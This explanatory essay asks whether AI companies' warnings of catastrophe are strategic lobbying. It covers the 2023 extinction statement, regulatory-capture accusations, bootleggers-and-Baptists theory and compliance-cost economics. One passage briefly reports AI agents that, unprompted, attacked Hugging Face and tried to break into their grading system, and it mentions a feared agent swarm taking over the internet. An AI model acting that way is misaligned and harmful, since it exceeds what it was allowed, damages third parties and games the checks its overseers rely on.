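# Are AI Companies' Warnings of Catastrophe Strategic? Risk Claims, Lobbying and the Cost of Regulation

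## What AI companies have conceded, and the accusation against them

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and some of their leaders say it could cause human extinction. The same companies lobby over the laws that would govern them. Since 2023, critics have argued that these activities are connected, because alarm about extinction pushes governments towards rules that only large, established firms can afford to follow. Anthropic, which critics accuse most often, disputes this and points to the exemptions for small developers in the bills it has supported.

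A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as any that exist at the time. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from their models, by selling subscriptions to people and firms and by charging software developers for the amount of text a model processes. So far this revenue has not covered their costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 through 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion, while Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2025. Investors are counting on future profits. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox,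 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, so customers use them over the internet without getting a copy. Meta has released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one threatens the seller's business, and much of the dispute over motives stems from that threat.

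Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death or comparable damage. Existential risk is the part that covers human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The companies usually describe two ways such harm could happen. People could misuse a model to make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or the model itself could act against its makers' intentions and they could be unable to stop it.

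### From one sentence to a plan for slowing down

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three frontier developers, signed the statement. So did many scientists who did not run such companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security. It also notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

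David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had the idea of a one-sentence statement, and the companies did not write it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the Center showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, before it reached the laboratories, and that more than 350 people signed. Hinton had left Google the same month to speak freely. A stake in future licensing rules might explain why Altman signed, but it does not explain why Hinton or Bengio did.

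The statement contains no proposal for a law, but Altman had already made some. Two weeks earlier he had told a Senate subcommittee that the risks warranted government intervention, and he supported a government licence for makers of the largest models. With two colleagues he also proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Suspicion took hold early partly because a licence is an obvious way to keep competitors out of a market. It also took hold because the company heads signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them, while few people at the leading laboratories had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists, including Musk, had signed that letter.

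By 2026 the companies were conceding more. In July over 1,300 employees, drawn from every American frontier developer, signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter from their official accounts.

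On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to, and had tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He also defended not joining the calls for a pause in 2023, arguing that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers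 much about controlling stronger ones.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify it.

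Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company may redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it. The second step needs a waiver from the American government, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. For the third step, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on self-improvement and compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles.

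Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) presents both men as supporters. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan and that Musk named no policy at all. Infobae objected more sharply that Anthropic had promised only to let others monitor it on its own, while any actual slowdown depended on everyone else.

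That objection became somewhat weaker on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic had already taken, including delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The law he wants would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model and could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible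 and undesirable".

### The accusation

Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, an American agency that never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years.

Andrew Ng made this accusation in October 2023. Ng teaches at Stanford, co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman. He told the *Australian Financial Review*, as quoted by OODA Loop, that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He also thought the danger was greatly exaggerated, a separate claim that could be false even if he was right about the companies' motive.

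In a post of 29 October 2023 quoted by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He portrayed Hinton and Bengio as helping this effort without being part of it, writing that they were "giving ammunition" to people who lobbied for a ban on open AI research. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, LeCun also blames the "superiority complex" of companies that think only they can build AI safely. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with the first, because a person with that complex would be arrogant but sincere.

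David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's adviser on AI, brought the charge into government. In May 2025 he acknowledged on a podcast that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but complained that Anthropic inflated them. By October he was accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. The dispute seems to have started with California's Senate Bill 53, a law on transparency and whistleblowers at AI developers that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules with thresholds (levels of computation, cost or revenue above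 which a rule applies) to protect startups could help the whole industry. Sacks had business interests in AI himself. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* notes that his fund, Craft Ventures, had invested that July in an AI startup that serves government contractors, though he and the fund said they had sold most of their AI holdings.

Amodei's September essay revived the quarrel. Sacks, by then out of that post, told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel", and he called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall took his side. It argued that a large company can easily pay for an audit but a startup cannot, whereas legal liability for harm grows with what a product does, and that Amodei had said nothing about liability. Amodei addressed liability in his November essay, writing that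 regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. The Townhall article also names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. Meta can pay audit fees more easily than Anthropic can, so the threat to Meta would have to come from rules that a freely downloadable model cannot satisfy.

Conservative writers pressed hardest on who would do the inspecting. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic, its investors and their friends control the whole network of safety institutions from which the auditors would come, though the article mostly describes funding and personal ties. People within the field have a milder version of the same worry. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models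 and now works for an independent evaluator, observes that the companies were vowing to set their own auditing parameters and pick their own graders, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says in the same article that the leading companies are building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason".

Critics on the left, and some former insiders, want more regulation than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered the November essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the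 political will to act. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Kokotajlo fears that the companies will escape serious regulation, whereas Sacks fears that they will get a regulator that stifles their rivals. One law could have both effects if it were very expensive to obey and prevented very little harm, but the two critics would look for different evidence.

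The labs disagree about these risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has consistently dismissed fears of extinction, and LeCun, while he worked there, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement, but a few weeks later its chief executive said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells most of the chips developers use to train their models. In September 2026 he took a call from Trump on stage at a conference and agreed with him that there had been too much alarm. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales, and strict rules on open-weight models would hurt Meta, so companies' reassurances deserve as much suspicion as their warnings.

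### How the United States makes rules for AI

Lobbying means trying to influence legislators and officials on behalf of an interest, usually for pay. US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report how much they spend on it. Those reports don't cover an essay on a chief executive's website, even when senators read it.

Rules can come from four places. State legislatures can pass statutes, such as California's Senate Bill 53. Congress can legislate for the whole country, as Amodei and Casar both want, though in very different ways. The president can act through executive orders and agencies. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering an order that would have created a formal government review of new models before release, but Trump balked, and the White House made the review voluntary. Alberto, in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, credits the administration's initial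 change of position mainly to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first withheld it from the public. Finally, companies can sign voluntary accords, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which favours the kind of outside evaluation Amodei had proposed but is not legally binding.

Much of the dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 its supporters in Washington tried to block state regulation of AI while offering no federal rules to replace it, and Amodei opposed them. He now argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that stricter state laws survive. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about frontier models but would let Congress override state laws on matters such as deepfakes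 and content labels. Preemption bears directly on motive because a company that asks for federal regulation may be asking for more regulation, or for one mild law that overrides several strict ones. The two requests can sound the same, and the preemption clause is where they differ.

Why a company warns of catastrophe, whether the warning is true, and whether the rule it proposes is good are separate questions. On motive, what would a company do differently if its warnings were strategic? Does complying with AI laws burden new firms more than established ones, and do the laws the companies support apply to small firms at all? Could the warnings serve some other purpose, such as impressing investors or heading off stricter laws? Did the companies back the bills that their warnings implied were needed, and how much did they spend to change them? Did their leaders say the same things before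 they had anything to sell, and have they since given up anything that an insincere company would have kept?

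## What it would mean for a warning to be strategic

A warning is strategic if its content, timing or emphasis depends on what the speaker gains by it, whether or not the speaker believes it. The test is whether the warning would have changed if the speaker had stood to gain something different but had held the same belief about the danger. Suppose that in September 2026 Amodei had been just as worried about swarms of agents, but Anthropic had had no rivals for a new law to slow down. If he would then have published his essay later or toned it down, the hope of hampering rivals shaped the essay he did publish, even if he believed every sentence of it.

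Whether a warning is strategic can depend on which payoff one imagines changing. A warning can bring a company market share, investment, prestige, recruits or a milder law than it would otherwise face. A company might issue a warning in good part because it needs to hire researchers who worry about AI, and not at all because it hopes for a licensing system. Warnings can also be more or less strategic. Almost any large company chooses the date and wording of its public statements for effect, so nearly all such statements are at least slightly strategic. The critics' charge is interesting only if companies would express much less alarm without the payoff.

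Nobody can observe what AI companies would have said in September 2026 if their incentives had been different. The nearest substitutes are what the same people said before they had a product to sell, what equally informed people with other interests say, and what companies say where the law punishes false statements.

### Belief and benefit

A speaker may or may not believe a warning and may or may not profit from it, and all four combinations occur. The table shows what to expect in each case from a candid speaker, who says what she believes regardless of profit, and from an opportunist, who says whatever is profitable whether or not she believes it.

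| | Warning pays | Warning costs |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes in the danger | Both warn | The candid speaker warns; the opportunist keeps quiet or reassures |
| Speaker does not believe in it | The candid speaker reassures; the opportunist warns | Both reassure |

The head of a closed-model company may think AI could kill everyone and may also expect to earn more under a government licence. He could give the same warning from either motive, so we can't tell why he spoke by showing that he profits. Much of the public argument about Altman and Amodei remains unresolved because critics who show that the two men would gain and defenders who show that they seem to believe what they say could both be right.

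A warning is better evidence of belief when the speaker loses by giving it, because an opportunist in that position would not warn. Hinton, who gave up his job at Google to speak freely, comes close to that position.

Ng accuses companies of spreading fear to avoid competing with free models, which suggests that they benefit from warnings they don't believe. Sacks accuses Anthropic of inflating legitimate worries, which a company can do for profit even if it believes in the danger. Evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincerely afraid would therefore answer Ng's accusation but not fully answer Sacks's.

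People who don't believe in a risk and stand to lose from warnings about it will offer reassurance. LeCun may well have meant it when he dismissed the existential threat, but an opportunist in his job at Meta would have said the same thing.

### Lying, motivated belief and selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition of lying is universally accepted, and it criticizes the usual dictionary definition partly for requiring the statement to be false. The 2008 version of the entry gives the most common alternative, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a liar asserts something he believes to be false in order to deceive the hearer about it. By that standard, an executive who thought talk of extinction was nonsense but signed the 2023 statement would have lied, even if AI later turned out to be deadly. An executive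 who was sincerely worried but turned out to be wrong would not have lied.

If a company believes its own warning, the warning is not a lie even when it is strategic, but it can still mislead. For example, a company could truthfully say that it wants a federal AI law without mentioning the clause that would preempt state laws.

Motivated belief is harder to detect because the payoff changes what the person believes. Someone who has talked himself into a convenient view would keep giving the same warning if the payoff disappeared, so his warning passes the counterfactual test. But he might have reached a different view if his interests had been different over the previous ten years. He is sincere, but his conviction is weaker evidence of danger than it would be if he had reached it against his interests.

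In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) suggests that AI developers who warn about their own work are advertising its importance. He recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Such vanity could shape what developers believe or only what they choose to stress. But money gives most developers a reason to doubt the danger, since it is uncomfortable to believe that the product their fortune depends on might kill millions of people.

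Andreessen also distrusts AI safety professionals, writing that anyone who draws a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably in it for the money. But people who fear AI look for jobs addressing the dangers they fear, so salaries and beliefs will go together even if no salary ever changed anyone's mind. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objects that one of its links leads to researchers who already worked at Stanford when they began studying AI's benefits and dangers, and who found many benefits and some causes for concern. The best way to tell whether pay shaped someone's opinion is to check what they said before taking the job.

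However, selection does weaken the evidence from employees' warnings. Over 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development. If those companies attract people who were already worried, the signatures are not 1,300 independent judgements by people who became alarmed after looking at the technology.

### Whose motive it is

"Anthropic's motive" is shorthand for several things. A founder may have been convinced of AI's risks before the company existed and also own shares worth a fortune. An engineer may share that conviction but have no say in lobbying. The policy team's job is to win over legislators. The company has no beliefs apart from those of its people, but its pattern of conduct can depend on profit even if no individual is scheming.

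Suppose a company's researchers write ten honest papers on AI policy and its managers publish the four that suit the business. The managers might give reasons unrelated to profit, such as timing or tone, and believe them. The researchers all mean what they wrote, but which papers the public reads still depends on the company's commercial interests. Investors add to the pressure, because a frontier developer needs billions of dollars for computing power and has trouble raising it if its own policy proposals threaten investors' returns.

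Filtering honest opinions is one form of agenda-setting, which experts on AI policy regard as the industry's main channel of influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 of them. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, and nine information management, meaning control over what policymakers and the public learn. The interviews record experts' impressions of how influence works and don't measure how often it succeeds. The interviewees worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others.

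A founder's private letters can therefore show what the founder believes, but the company may still be using its warnings strategically. If a cynical lobbying memo shows that the policy team was doing so, that doesn't mean the founder lied. The company's record on actual bills is better evidence of its strategy than what anyone there believes or intends.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have a standard account of how moral conviction and profit end up supporting the same law. Bruce Yandle worked it out after 1976, when he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed regulations proposed by other agencies. He had expected to teach regulators economics, but many already knew it. To his surprise, industry representatives were sometimes afraid that he would get rid of expensive rules.

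Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) starts from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, favoured them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Officials were content too, since a uniform closing day is easy to enforce. The Baptists and bootleggers did not need to meet or agree on anything. Yandle argued that companies want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built rule can do this while the public sees it only as serving the public interest.

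In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that profiting firms care more about a rule's details than its principle, a point that bears directly on AI bills. Bootleggers would not have backed a ban on Sunday drinking, because they wanted less competition but just as much drinking. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers to clean the smoke from every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States welcomed the law, as did most environmental groups, but western miners of cleaner coal had no reason to. From such cases Yandle listed clues that firms are profiting behind a moral campaign, including rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, and exemptions for existing operators.

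Andreessen applied the theory to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open source. He repeated the comparison that July on his firm's podcast (Fortune, 2023). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. LeCun's complaint that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to corporate lobbyists follows the same pattern. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) similarly warns that well-meaning academics who talk about existential risk can promote corporate interests without intending to.

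In the original story, the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people, but Anthropic's critics say the company is both. Yandle described similar bootleggers as turning up "in Baptist costumes". After the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, for example, American corn growers defended a threatened subsidy for corn-based fuel by praising its effect on global warming. According to Sloboda's 2017 review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a later book by Yandle and the present-day economist Adam Smith, the book calls it the covert strategy when a firm lobbies for a policy that profits it and adopts the moral advocate's rhetoric.

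Combining the roles removes an independent check on the warning. A Baptist who earns nothing from Sunday closing is a useful witness on whether drinking does harm. When the company that warns of the danger also profits from the remedy, legislators need witnesses who don't, such as Hinton and Bengio. Combining the roles also weakens enforcement. Yandle observes that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to watch over the restrictions, which works because the Baptists want the law obeyed for its own sake. When a company helps write the rule and then chooses its own inspectors, nobody with that motive monitors compliance, which is roughly Stosz's complaint about the companies' plans for auditing.

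A temperance campaigner and a bootlegger would disagree in public over a ban on drinking at home. When one company has both motives, the disagreement takes place in a meeting, and outsiders see only the resulting position. They can still look at how the company responds to versions of a rule that keep the safety benefit and drop the commercial one. For instance, a company that mainly wants safety should accept an exemption for small developers, provided that those developers are not the ones building dangerous models, while a company that mainly wants protection from small developers should resist it.

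### What motive leaves open

In the early 1990s the American government restricted logging on millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the much larger federal restrictions drove up the price of lumber, and the company's profits rose by 81 per cent to $86.6 million in a single quarter. Yandle, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes this as a win for both bootleggers and Baptists. Weyerhaeuser's profits are no evidence about whether the owl was in danger, and AI companies' profits are likewise no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, which depends on what the models can do and whether people can control them.

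The merit of a rule is also separate from the motives behind it, since a sincere regulator can write a bad rule and a self-interested company can propose a good one. Yandle describes a rule that failed without any help from bootleggers. The government required catalytic converters on cars to cut pollution. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so thrifty drivers bought leaded petrol, which ruined the converters. By his account, emissions ended up higher than they would have been with slight changes to engines. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, but adds that this does not make all regulation "futile or malign". Even Andreessen, who calls the bootleggers venal, concedes that impugning motives is not enough and that both groups' arguments need an answer on their merits.

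Motive matters when outsiders cannot check a company's argument. A company's reasons for publishing an experiment are irrelevant if others can repeat it. But when a company announces that a model is too dangerous to release, most people have to rely on its word about what the model can do, so they need to know whether it would have made the same announcement about a harmless one. *Law Proofing the Future* lists this information gap between industry and regulators among the conditions that make regulatory capture more likely. Outside evaluators with real access narrow the gap by testing a company's private claims.

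Motive also matters when somebody has to write the rule. Sincerity helps less here than it does with private information, since a company that truly fears catastrophe may still favour the safeguards it already has and overlook what they would cost a rival. Yandle noted that regulators have costs of their own and prefer simple rules that are cheap to enforce, so an overworked agency may be glad of a ready-made draft. To examine how widely companies try to exert such influence, AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* applied a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture to 100 articles about AI policy and found 249 cases. The articles appeared around the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and three international summits, when lobbying was most newsworthy, so the count is evidence of how varied the reported tactics are, but not of how often companies normally use them. The remedies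 in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* include technical expertise inside government and independent funding for AI research, both of which would let legislators take a company's warning seriously without adopting its draft.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence about motive varies enormously in strength, and Bayes' rule provides a way to compare one piece with another:

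posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here, a sincere company believes its warnings and would give them even if it gained nothing, while an insincere company does not believe them and gives them for the gain. The prior odds are the odds that a company is sincere before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the company is sincere, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is insincere. All the numbers below are invented to show the method.

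Suppose the odds that a company is sincere start at 1 to 1. Suppose too that a sincere company would warn of catastrophe in public with probability 0.9, and an insincere company that expected to profit would do so with probability 0.8. The ratio is about 1.1, so a warning raises the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose the company also supports a rule that binds only itself. A sincere company might do this with probability 0.5, since it could still think the rule badly drafted or fear losing ground to careless rivals. An insincere one might do it with probability 0.1, for the good publicity. The ratio is 5, which raises the odds to about 5.6 to 1 and the probability of sincerity to 85 per cent. A sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 4 would reach 58 per cent on the same evidence.

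A company's refusal to support the rule is also evidence about its sincerity. In this example a sincere company refuses with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.9, a ratio of about 0.56. For someone who started at even odds and heard the warning, the refusal would lower confidence that the company is sincere from 53 to 38 per cent. It is an arithmetical mistake to treat support as proof of good faith but refusal as ordinary business prudence.

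A ratio is large when an insincere company would rarely do the thing in question. This is the idea behind a costly signal, an act that would hurt an insincere speaker too much to be worth imitating. Repeating a warning adds much less evidence. Once a chief executive has published one alarming essay, a second is likely whether or not the company is sincere, so its ratio is close to 1. Multiplying by 1.1 for every new essay would count the same evidence repeatedly.

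These two types leave out the company Sacks described, which believes in the danger and exaggerates it for gain. The example below adds it as a third type, again with invented numbers, and gives each type a starting probability of one third.

| Type of company | Chance it warns | Chance it supports a rule binding only itself | Probability after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes, and would say the same without the gain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 56% |
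| Believes, and adjusts its warnings for gain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 34% |
| Does not believe | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10% |

There is now a 90 per cent probability that this company believes its own warnings, but still a 44 per cent probability that gain shapes them. Evidence can nearly settle whether a company is lying and still leave us very uncertain whether its warnings are strategic.

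## How fixed compliance costs can favour established firms

A company that used fear of AI against its competitors would need the resulting law to hurt them more than it hurt the company. Fixed compliance costs could have this effect. A firm may have to hire lawyers, write procedures and pay auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and a large firm can spread these costs over far more revenue. Economists call a firm already established in a market an incumbent and one trying to get in an entrant, and they have studied for half a century how incumbents can gain from rules that burden everyone.

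### Why an industry would ask for rules

The economist George Stigler claimed that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. American oil refiners, for example, had enough political power to win quotas on imported oil, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that the refiners sought quotas instead of cash because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered refining.

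He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that rules will often slow the growth of new firms as well. By his account, the federal deposit insurer had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 per cent. More than 5,000 applicants a year sought certificates to haul freight between states, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely. In both industries, an agency could turn newcomers away. The government licence that Altman proposed in 2023 resembles these cases much more closely than a law requiring companies to publish safety plans does.

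Stigler also tested whether rules follow economic interests. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. The weight limits were looser in states where farms had many trucks, and in states where the railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if governments were protecting their highways. The pattern therefore fits a mixture of private pressure and public purpose, although some rules are hard to explain except as protection for railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

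Small firms have more political influence than their market share suggests. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. If legislators favour small AI developers in the same way, a large company may support an exemption for them only because the bill needs it to pass. In that case, its support is weaker evidence of good faith than if it had proposed the exemption unprompted.

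### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler explained why firms want fewer competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. They contrasted this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market, hoping to recover the money later. A large firm that does this loses money faster than its victim. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if they all stay in business, because they produce less and it can raise its price. Salop and Scheffman list government regulations and product standards among the ways to do this, and note that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

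Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The small firms sell until the cost of producing one more unit (the marginal cost) equals the price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining demand. A rule that raises the small firms' marginal costs makes them sell less, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It is sure to gain if the price rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $3 to the small firms' marginal cost and $1 to the dominant firm's average cost, and the price rises by $2. The dominant firm then earns an extra dollar on every unit. If customers could easily do without the product, the price might rise by only 50 cents, and the dominant firm would lose from the rule unless it could make up the difference by changing its output.

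This version fits AI safety rules imperfectly. Writing a risk assessment does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a firm already in the market no reason to raise its price. But a fixed cost can determine whether a firm is in the market at all, an effect that Salop and Scheffman mention briefly. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) models this effect and shows that a firm can profit from a rule that costs it as much as it costs its rivals, or even more.

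A rule that raises every firm's fixed costs can increase one firm's profit by driving out a competitor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before fixed costs, a market would yield $36 million a year to a single firm, $16 million each to two firms, or $9 million each to three. If the fixed cost is $10 million, two firms make a profit of $6 million each and a third stays out. If a new rule raises the fixed cost to $16 million, two firms can no longer both make a profit, so one leaves. The remaining firm makes $20 million ($36 million minus $16 million), more than three times its old profit. As the only firm, it would be better off than before at any fixed cost below $30 million.

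The result depends on how quickly profit falls as firms enter. In the example, a second firm reduces the first firm's profit by $20 million, while a third reduces each of the others' profits by only $7 million. Hviid and Olczak prove that when each additional competitor reduces profit by less than the one before, as in most standard models, a firm gains by raising fixed costs just enough to push one rival out.

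The argument also depends on the firm behind the rule being the one that stays in the market. The defence of this assumption is that no firm would push for a higher cost and then leave, so its rivals will expect it to stay and will exit. This is less convincing for AI, where some leading firms lose billions of dollars a year and the first to run out of money might be the one that asked for the rule.

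Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that a firm may support a rule that appears to be against its interests because it expects the rule to leave it with fewer competitors. An AI company that asks the government to regulate it is therefore not necessarily showing sincerity by accepting a loss. To tell, one would have to know what the rule costs the company and what it costs everyone else.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

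The share of revenue a firm spends on a fixed compliance cost halves each time its revenue doubles. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a firm with annual revenue of $20 million must spend half of it to comply. A firm with $500 million spends 2 per cent, and one with $65 billion spends about 0.015 per cent.

These percentages show who suffers most from the rule but not whether it keeps anyone out. An entrant compares the profit it expects, V, with the cost of entering the market, E, plus the compliance costs it will have to pay. It stays out if

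V < E + F

where all three amounts cover the whole period the investors care about. A yearly cost of $10 million therefore counts as $50 million over five years, ignoring interest. If entering costs $100 million, the rule deters entrants who expect to earn between $100 million and $150 million. Those who expect less would have stayed out anyway, and those who expect more will still come in.

An incumbent gains from the rule only if

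q × G > C

where G is the profit it would otherwise lose to an entrant, q is the chance that the rule keeps out an entrant who would have come, and C is the incumbent's own compliance cost. Suppose a large company would lose $1 billion a year to a new rival and would pay $10 million a year to comply. The rule is worth having if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of keeping the rival out. If only $100 million is at stake, the chance must exceed 10 per cent.

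A very large incumbent can thus profit from a rule that will probably deter no one. This makes the critics' theory plausible but also easy to abuse, since assuming a large G and a q of a few per cent can justify almost any suspicion. The real value of q depends heavily on E. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) analyses the market for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Even without regulation, this market tends towards a few producers, or just one, because training a frontier model is very expensive and serving each extra customer is cheap. If entry costs $5 billion, an extra $50 million of compliance raises the total by 1 per cent, which will deter few investors who were willing to risk the $5 billion.

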